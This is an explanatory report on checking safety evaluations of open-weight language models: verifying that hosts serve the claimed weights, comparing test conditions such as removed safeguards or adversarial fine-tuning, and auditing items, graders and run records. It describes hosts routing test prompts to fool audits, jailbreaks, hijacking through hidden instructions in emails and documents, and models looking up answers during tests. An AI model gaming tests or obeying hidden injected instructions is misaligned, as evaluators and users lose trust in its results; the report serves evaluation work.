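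The reference scores come without margins of error, so an evaluator whose run scores 96 on AIME2025 must decide whether the 2.4-point gap from the reference is due to a fault or chance. Evaluators should set the acceptable margin before the run. They can also use a score from a developer's report as their reference, as NIST's AI centre did with DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

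A matching score is good evidence that nothing is badly broken, but weak evidence that the right model was tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%. On another benchmark, the 8-bit version scored higher. A low score is also ambiguous if the host doesn't disclose its temperature setting, because a higher temperature can reduce accuracy.

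None of the Verifier's tests measures refusals. A host could add a hidden instruction to comply with every request and still get full marks in mathematics. Developers of open-weight models could address this by publishing a reference refusal rate for a small set of harmless-looking and harmful prompts, along with the settings and grader used to measure it.

### Comparing many answers

A benchmark scores each answer only as right or wrong, which discards most of the information in it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed comparing the answers themselves. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the host and a trusted local copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the answers a model might give and the probability of each.

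The test relies on a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two answers from the host, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a host answer. In symbols:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference distribution, from which y and y′ are independent answers. Q is the host's distribution, from which z and z′ are independent answers. E means the average, and k is a measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues got their best results from a simple one, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They compare only answers to the same prompt and then average over the prompts. (Cai and colleagues call the same quantity MMD².)

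Suppose all answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two host answers match at 26, and a reference answer and a host answer match at 18. The MMD is 20 + 26 − 2 × 18 = 10. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be 20 and the MMD would be 0.

Because samples are small, chance will usually produce a figure slightly different from 0. One way to allow for this is to pool the two sets of answers, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate the MMD. If the original figure is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the host.

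Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five models they had altered by lowering the precision or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise its own text. They used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

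They then audited 31 endpoints (services that each offer one model) from nine hosts in summer 2024. The endpoints offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The host Perplexity failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

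The figure of 11 out of 31 is too old to show how a host behaves today. It also doesn't mean that 11 endpoints were worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two versions correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy.

### Newer tests and harmless differences

A dishonest host might become suspicious if it receives the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the host only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the reference model, scores every answer by how predictable its tokens are to that model, and notes where the host's answer ranks among the local ones. If the host is running the same model, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest, so clustered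 ranks mean that something has changed.

With equal numbers of requests, the rank test usually detected 4-bit models better than MMD did. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was much better at finding a hidden jailbreaking prompt, which matters more in a safety evaluation. Its power was between 0.86 and 0.90, averaged over every possible share of altered answers.

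Zhu and colleagues also traced a misleading result to a missing space. When they checked Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosting service, the MMD test flagged it every time, but the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character and ruined the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials.

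Requiring identical text is an even stricter test, and it would reject honest hosts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with randomness turned off, so that the model should always choose the most likely token, but no host's outputs exactly matched the local ones. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one the model chooses and all the text after it.

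*API-TAIL* allows for honest variation. It measures how unlikely each of the host's answers is under a local copy of the claimed model, and finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look normal. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more unlikely than expected. To set the threshold for this count, the researchers ran the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, system prompts and repetition penalties. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints they considered honest. They judged honesty from the hosts' own descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting, so they can't rule out a dishonest host among the 26.

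Bruckner's 2026 audit checks a model's identity using only one-word answers. Models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 tend to repeat particular answers. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44. With the threshold set to give equal error rates, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors.

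Bruckner also used OpenRouter to compare 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to offer the same model. In ten pairs, the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result when he describes it as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show, because the 5% threshold marks unusually similar models. He also stresses that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain the differences. For a safety report, such a result is a reason to ask the host what it is running and to attribute the scores to that host's version, not to the released checkpoint.

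### Hosts that mix models or recognise tests

A host that wants to save money without getting caught can send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from a full-precision Llama model and its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

Newer tests do better, though not in every case. With 200 requests and 10% of answers from a substitute, *API-TAIL* had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power in the main comparison, after the researchers allowed for the same honest variation. TokenRhythm ran this comparison of its own method with its rivals, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In one combination with long answers, API-TAIL almost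 never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. It also passed hosts running 4-bit weights when answers were short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise finds that detection of lower precision depends on the prompts and the model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found one that charged the official GPT-5 price for an endpoint whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

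Public benchmarks are easy to recognise, so a host could also send their prompts to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. It would then pass the Kimi Vendor Verifier because the test prompts really did go to Kimi. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and mixing them with the safety items, but many safety items are still obvious. A host that sends requests about explosives to a different model, or through a filter, may still pass a check based on requests for random numbers.

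Asking a model what it is doesn't establish which model was tested. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their model family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could usually make them claim to be a different model.

### Proof from hardware

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably expose a determined host, and argue for hardware attestation. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host can't secretly alter. The processor hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can compare the signed result with published hashes, so the hash check also works on a computer the outsider can't inspect.

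The slowdown seems tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 16% longer to arrive, but total output fell by only 3%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. A model with a trillion parameters needs many processors, so these figures may not hold for the largest open-weight models.

A host can also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right computation. Producing these proofs used to be impractically slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation to audit language models, and its experiments include replacing Llama 3 70B with the 8B version and 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones.

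Attestation requires the host's cooperation, suitable processors, and serving software that outsiders can read and measure. It also moves trust from the host to the chip's manufacturer. With open weights, anyone can calculate the correct hashes from the released files. But a signed measurement covers only what the host chooses to include. If it covers the weights but not the chat template or system prompt, the host could run the correct checkpoint with an instruction never to refuse.

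## Stating the condition in which the model was tested

In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of their offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's AI centre CAISI, seems to contradict this, because the model refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber requests.

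Both findings can be true. CAISI's 30 requests each had a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten multi-step tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) but had no openly malicious framing, and the model refused none of them. The two teams also accessed the model differently, SaferAI through Z.ai's API and CAISI by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

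A safety report should state which safeguards were active during the test and what anyone had done beforehand to change the model's behaviour.

### What each condition can show

Evaluators can run the weights as released, without filters or changes. This shows what an ordinary user gets after downloading the model. In the invented fraud benchmark, the model tested this way gave unsafe answers to 36 of the 200 requests.

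If evaluators test a model with outside filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, the result shows what customers of one service get. A filter might cut the number of unsafe answers from 36 to 8, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

Evaluators can also test a version with reduced refusals to find out what the model can already do for someone who gets past its safeguards. This version still can't explain something the model never learned. Further training can teach the model what it doesn't know, so some evaluators train it to be as dangerous as they can make it. This lets them estimate the worst that a skilled and well-equipped attacker could do with the weights.

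Some results from one condition also apply to others. If the released model can already carry out a serious cyberattack, attackers don't need to modify it. If highly skilled evaluators with plenty of computing power fail to make a model dangerous in some field, the released version probably isn't dangerous in that field either. But a low score for the released model doesn't rule out danger after modification, because it may just reflect refusals. A low score with refusals reduced doesn't rule it out either, because it may reflect gaps in knowledge that an attacker could fill. Rates of harmful compliance don't carry over in either direction. A model retrained for biological misuse might answer all 200 fraud requests, but that wouldn't show how often a bank's chatbot would comply.

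*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards. It illustrates the point with four closed models. The researchers gave the models a quiz on potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the quiz, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Using thresholds that they call arbitrary, the researchers concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through an API, provided that OpenAI kept the weights secure. An open-weight developer can't meet that condition, so if o1 had been an open-weight model, its quiz score would have mattered much more than its refusals.

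The difference between the two conditions may be greatest for the largest models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap was wider for larger models. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap measured on a small model will be the same for a larger one in the same family.

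Vague descriptions make it hard to tell which condition a developer tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* notes that Anthropic evaluated "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. Readers need to know what share of requests the altered version still refused. Meta's statement about Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, was vaguer and could describe any of the conditions above: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities".

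Evaluators may need to test the same model in more than one condition. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three closed American models that the public can't use, with their system-level safeguards (the protections around a model, such as filters) switched off. For its safeguard tests, CAISI switched these protections back on for the closed models it tested, and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone hosting it at home or at work would. Opus 4.8's exploit-building score from the capability tests therefore doesn't measure what the public could get from the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting access conditions separately from measured behaviour for a similar reason.

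### How refusals distort capability scores

SaferAI also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, which refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the benchmarks. If evaluators count refusals as failures, a model like this can score lower than a less capable model that attempts everything. If they exclude refusals, its score covers only the tasks it attempted, which may be the easiest or the least dangerous.

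The arithmetic shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose helper-9B, the invented model from the fraud example, takes a cybersecurity test with 50 tasks. It solves 9, fails 16 and refuses 25. Its score is 9/50 = 18% if refusals count as failures, and 9/25 = 36% if they don't count at all. Nobody knows how it would have done on the 25 refused tasks, so its score without refusals could be anywhere in this range:

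solved / all tasks ≤ score without refusals ≤ (solved + refused) / all tasks

For helper-9B, the range is 18% to 68%. A larger test with the same proportion of refusals would leave it just as wide. To narrow it, the evaluators must get the model to attempt the tasks it refused.

Evaluators should also report failures separately from refusals and describe how far the model got. A pass-or-fail test scores both a refusal and a near miss as zero, although the near miss is much more worrying. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, which ran the model on its own machines, describes challenges in which GLM-5.2 did not reach the goal but still ran code on the target or got into an internal network.

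Switching off outside filters removes some refusals but not those the model learned in training. CAISI left these learned safeguards active in every model, so refusals may have lowered some of the capability scores it measured. Refusals are unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, because the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's safeguard tests. The closed models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 40.7% and 38.1%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber capabilities to be close to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same conclusion from its own narrow cyber tasks.

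Evaluators can also test the same knowledge with harmless questions. FAR.AI's researchers had no access to versions of the four closed models without safeguards, so they chose quiz questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. This works for factual knowledge, but a model that passes a chemistry quiz may still be unable to plan a dangerous project.

Jailbreaks are a poor substitute for a version with reduced refusals. When CAISI put its malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2 with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, the answers tended to contain less relevant detail than answers obtained without a jailbreak. An evaluator who relied on jailbroken answers could underestimate what the model can do. Altering a model to reduce refusals can also damage it, which may be why the version with safeguards scored higher in the two OpenAI tests. Evaluators can check for this by giving the original and altered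 versions the same harmless questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that OpenAI considered before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an adversary could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules on severe risks. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

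*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of an adversary and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The assumed adversary had OpenAI's own training technology, which the model card calls "field-leading". OpenAI then compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of closed models, including its own o3.

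The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High either. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well or better. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

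This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because few real attackers have anything like OpenAI's resources. If OpenAI couldn't make the model highly dangerous, a criminal group with rented processors probably couldn't have done so at the time. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's rating of o3. Training methods also improve, so an attacker in 2027 may have better data and techniques than OpenAI used in 2025, and will be able to use them on the same weights. A report of a worst-case result should therefore state when the test was done as well as describe the adversary.

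OpenAI did not release its retrained versions, so outsiders can't rerun these tests, though the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the study. Anyone with enough expertise and computing power can still train the released weights and see whether they get further than OpenAI did.

The second question is about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as how much a release would raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It reports a high-level consensus that the openness of AI models should be judged by marginal risk. The reasoning is that an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another. However, as with scores judged only against the current leader, many small increases in risk could each pass and still add up to a large one. A report should therefore also state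 how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, which only OpenAI's first question covers.

Developers still make comparisons of this kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the cyber-offence risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as "Limited" and reports that Beam outperforms all Western open models but falls short of the leading open models. Readers need to know the condition in which each model was tested. If one developer's model has had weeks of extra training for cyberattacks and its rivals are tested as released, the comparison will exaggerate that model's lead.

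### A results table with one row per condition

Readers can't tell from the name of a condition how hard the evaluators tried. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and a safety score can be just as sensitive to the evaluators' choices. CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and it needed fewer attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the closed American models. "Resistant to hijacking" would therefore be a fair summary of only the first test.

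A report should therefore state the elicitation budget for each condition, meaning the number of attempts, the computing power, the staff time and any extra training. For agents, CAISI sets budgets in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

When an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, its total input is much larger than its unique input. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, but rereading brings its total input to 10 million. Its weighted count is 200,000 for output, plus 92,000 for unique input, plus 200,000 for total input. The sum is 492,000 weighted tokens, just within the 500,000 that CAISI allows for each task in one of its software tests.

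A table for helper-9B might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Elicitation budget | Unsafe answers to fraud requests | Cyber tasks solved / failed / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | One attempt per item; 500,000 weighted tokens per cyber task | 36 of 200 | 9 / 16 / 25 |
| With the developer's filter | One attempt per item | 8 of 200 | Not tested |
| Refusals reduced | As for the released model, plus two days of staff time and 30 processor-hours of preparation | 194 of 200 | 24 / 25 / 1 |
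| Further training by a capable adversary | None | Not tested | Not tested |

The 194 unsafe answers in the third row mostly show that the evaluators succeeded in reducing refusals. The cyber column is more informative, because it shows that the model solved 48% of the tasks with refusals reduced, compared with 18% as released. Excluding refused tasks from the original score, which gave 36%, would also have made the model look safer than it was, because it was better at the tasks it had refused than at those it had attempted.

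Without the last row, a reader might take 48% for the worst case, even though nobody has tried to improve the model's hacking skills. CAISI addresses this in prose, stating that it tested no version of the model with its learned safeguards removed. It describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" because they measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report of a Swiss open model, has a table that marks some risks as "Evaluated" and others as "Partially evaluated". For privacy and intellectual property, the entry is "Mitigated by Design", with a note that the developers filtered the training data. Filtering may well help, but a table should separate precautions from test results, since a filter can miss things and only a test would show how many.

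### Can small developers afford worst-case tests?

Few developers have OpenAI's training technology, specialists or budget. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tests involving fine-tuning and other tampering are particularly hard to run at scale because of computing costs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and nobody could test each of them the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss. A strict requirement for such tests might also discourage small teams from releasing models, or leave the field to companies that can pay. A small team's worst-case test would also prove less, because a better-equipped attacker might make a model dangerous even if three researchers with one server could not.

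Cost is a much weaker objection to tests with reduced refusals. An attack that removes safeguards may cost only tens of dollars, and FAR.AI has published its toolkit for measuring the safety gap. A team that could afford to train a model can usually afford to test it without refusals. Training a model to be better at biology or hacking is more expensive.

Proportionality is the best reply to that part. Mougán and colleagues explain that under EU law a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A required evaluation is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim effectively enough, necessary if no less restrictive method would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing power, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment among the burdens.

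Adversarial training for biological weapons would be a suitable test for helper-9B, because it would reveal something about a serious risk. But it takes more resources than simpler tests, and it may be unnecessary if the model fails even basic biology questions with its refusals reduced and a much stronger open-weight model has already been through worst-case tests without reaching a dangerous level. The case for running it is stronger for a trillion-parameter model that already does well on biology tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar case for a tiered approach, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

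Mougán and colleagues note that there are no methods for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, which leaves regulators to rely more on their own judgment. A developer could exploit this to avoid an expensive test. One safeguard would be to require cheaper tests first and agree in advance which scores would trigger the expensive one.

Small developers can also ask for help from organisations that already have the specialists they lack. The Apertus team gave Spiez Lab, part of Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, early access to the model. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the model's offensive cyber capabilities.

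Cost is a weak reason for the largest developers not to report safety results. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at about $65 billion in July 2026, yet found that the company had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

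Paskov and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. Their proposed remedy is proportional, so a demand that every developer match OpenAI can't explain their finding that most of the 37 model families met none of its four practices. A small developer that can't afford adversarial training can at least write "not tested" in the last row of its table and make no claim about what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

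## Checking test items, graders and run records

A score can be wrong even when evaluators have tested the right model under the conditions they describe. The test may contain duplicate or faulty items, the model may have seen the questions before, some runs may have crashed, and the grader may have misjudged the answers. Evaluators can check for all of this before publishing. Outsiders can repeat most of the checks if they have open weights and good records.

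### Counting the items

Evaluators should record how many items the benchmark contains, how many they removed and why, how many they sent to the model, and how many they scored. These numbers often differ for good reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card gives results for 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because OpenAI had validated only those 477 on its own computers. A reader who knows this can ask whether the other 23 were unusually hard.

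The model card also describes TroubleshootingBench, a new test of laboratory skills with 52 protocols and three questions on each, for a total of 156. But Wallace and colleagues explain that the experts and models in their study answered only one question per protocol. Each question was therefore worth 1.9 percentage points of the score instead of 0.6.

Software can find duplicates by ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation and then looking for identical items. It can also list pairs that share long runs of words, for a person to review. These checks won't catch requests for the same thing in different words. Suppose 12 of the 200 requests in the invented fraud benchmark are lightly edited copies of others, and the model gave unsafe answers to nine of those copies. Removing the copies lowers its rate of unsafe answers from 18% (36/200) to 14.4% (27/188). The report should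 give the number of items removed, the rule for removing them and the score before and after.

### Wrong answer keys

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI changed 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions to require short written answers. Each question presents a published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure.

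Before the release of gpt-oss, METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for worst-case testing and asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR does not explain what the fault was or how far the scores fell. According to the model card, OpenAI reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, so answers available online may have been part of the problem.

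METR had asked about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not yet beaten the experts. METR thought this test might therefore decide whether OpenAI rated a model as High. An inflated score could have led to a higher rating than the model deserved.

Audits of capability tests suggest that faulty items are common. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many correct solutions. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

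SWE-bench Verified came out of an earlier human review meant to remove bad problems. OpenAI encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Mathematics problems have clearer answers, but errors still get through. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI released an update that corrected or removed faulty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, though not all of these errors were necessarily fatal.

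Evaluators usually check an answer key by having experts answer the items without seeing it, then investigating every disagreement. If that costs too much, they can start with the items that strong models fail, as OpenAI did. This finds keys that reject correct answers, but it tends to miss keys that accept wrong ones, because models pass those items. Checking a random sample of the remaining items helps catch these errors.

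The labels in a benchmark of harmful requests can be wrong. For example, a request for a fake bank message might come from a criminal or from a bank that trains its staff to spot fraud. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns that the choice of annotators can favour some people's views over others' without anyone noticing. It also finds that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviews rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. With this scoring, a wrong label can turn a pass on that item into a failure. Evaluators should disclose who reviewed the items, how they chose which ones to review, how many they changed, and how the changes affected the scores.

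### Contamination

A model with web access can look up the answers during a test. Wallace and colleagues had to prevent this in their hacking tests, which used public capture-the-flag challenges. Players in these challenges break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and often post their solutions online. The team used o3 to list every website with solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search several times, and blocked the sites. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or the challenge's name, except where the name was a common security term, and they saw no cheating.

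For ProtocolQA and a virology test, OpenAI used a blocklist and a program that flagged suspicious browsing, and staff read every flagged run. A model could still find a copy of the answers on a site missing from the blocklist, and the program could fail to flag cheating. The report should describe what the evaluators blocked, how many runs the program flagged and how many of those involved cheating.

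Exposure to test items during training is harder to check. Anyone can search published training data for the items, but an open-weight release need not include that data. Evaluators can instead give the model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Open weights also let them compare the probability the model assigns to an item's original wording with the probability it assigns to paraphrases. A model that recites the items was almost certainly trained on them, but a failure to recite them proves little, because a model can learn from an item without memorising it, and a developer may have trained it on reworded copies.

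New items are a better test. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept the best 52. No model reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Contamination is easier to check for with a downloaded checkpoint, because its training data can't include anything written after the download. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 18% of the original fraud requests but 31% of a new set with the same mix of topics. Contamination would be a likely explanation, but the new requests might simply be harder to recognise as fraud. To find out, the evaluators could give both sets to a model released before the original benchmark existed. If that model did equally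 well on both, the new requests probably aren't harder.

Evaluators who train a model themselves can also contaminate their own test. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a hacking version of gpt-oss on high school and college challenges, so they left that version out of the results for college challenges. They also dropped a few challenges from Cybench, another hacking benchmark, because those challenges overlapped with their other sets.

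### Failed and missing runs

A run can fail because the server runs out of memory or loses its connection, or because the grader returns text that the harness can't read. Evaluators should therefore give each planned run an identifier before they start, then compare the list of identifiers with the final records.

In an invented example, evaluators plan to send helper-9B 300 harmful requests five times each, or 1,500 runs. They have records for 1,472 runs, of which 60 (4.1%) contain a harmful answer. The outcomes of the other 28 are unknown, so the records give only a range for the rate across all planned runs, as with refused tasks. That range runs from 4.0% (60/1,500), if none of the 28 would have been harmful, to 5.9% (88/1,500), if all of them would have been.

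A developer can't yet claim a rate below 5% from these records. The 4.1% figure is a fair estimate only if the missing runs resemble the others, and they may not. Long answers are more likely to hit a time limit, and a complete answer to a harmful request is usually longer than a refusal.

Rerunning missing items is better than arguing about them. Evaluators should set the number of retries beforehand and keep records of failed attempts. Otherwise they could discard inconvenient runs as "failures" and repeat them until the rate looked acceptable.

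Failures caused by the model belong in its score. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often misjudged the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a promising approach, and an attacker using the model would run into the same problems. A run that ends because the evaluators' server crashed is missing data, since it shows nothing about the model. Each record therefore needs a code for how the run ended, such as a refusal, a failed attempt or a server crash, and the report should give the number of runs under each code for every model.

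Counting records won't reveal a run that finished but went wrong. For instance, a 2,000-token limit might cut off an answer just before the harmful part. The record would look complete, and the grader would pass it. Evaluators can search for answers that stop exactly at the limit and should read a random sample of the rest.

### Grader error

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model graders overlook serious failures. The team used SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing models when no suitable benchmark exists. One model plays the user, the model under test replies, and another model grades the conversation. The team took GPT-5's grades as the reference and counted how often a smaller grader rated a conversation "low" or "pass" when GPT-5 had rated it "critical" or "high". A grader with 4 billion parameters did this 44% of the time, compared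 with about 10% for graders with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. When GPT-5 regraded the conversations, it missed 4% of the serious failures it had found before.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, whose grades may be wrong. If all the graders make the same mistake, the comparison won't show it, so a sample of answers needs human review. OpenAI did this for its long-form questions on biological risk. It used a version of o1-preview without safeguards as the grader, compared the grades with a trusted biosecurity expert's, and adjusted the grader and the scoring instructions in response. The model card doesn't give a rate of agreement. Evaluators who adjust a grader this way should measure its accuracy on new answers, because it will probably do better on the ones used to adjust it.

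If evaluators know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rate. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true share of unsafe answers and q the share that the grader flags. Sensitivity, S, is the share of unsafe answers that it flags. Specificity, C, is the share of safe answers that it passes. The flags include the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it flags by mistake:

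q = pS + (1 − p)(1 − C)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = p(S + C − 1) + (1 − C)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of answers as unsafe. The estimated true rate of unsafe answers is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, that is about 67. The grader correctly flags about 53 of these and wrongly flags about 47 of the 933 safe answers, so nearly half of its 100 flags are mistakes even though it classifies most answers correctly.

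To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to read some of the answers. Reading all 100 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 900 unflagged ones is more efficient than sampling at random from all the answers, since 200 answers chosen that way would include only about 13 unsafe ones. If the readers judge 53 of the flagged answers and 3 of the sampled unflagged ones to be unsafe, the estimated total is 53 + 3 × 4.5 = 66.5, because each sampled unflagged answer represents 4.5 unflagged answers. This again gives a rate of 6.7%, but one more or one fewer unsafe answer in the unflagged sample would change the rate by almost half a percentage point.

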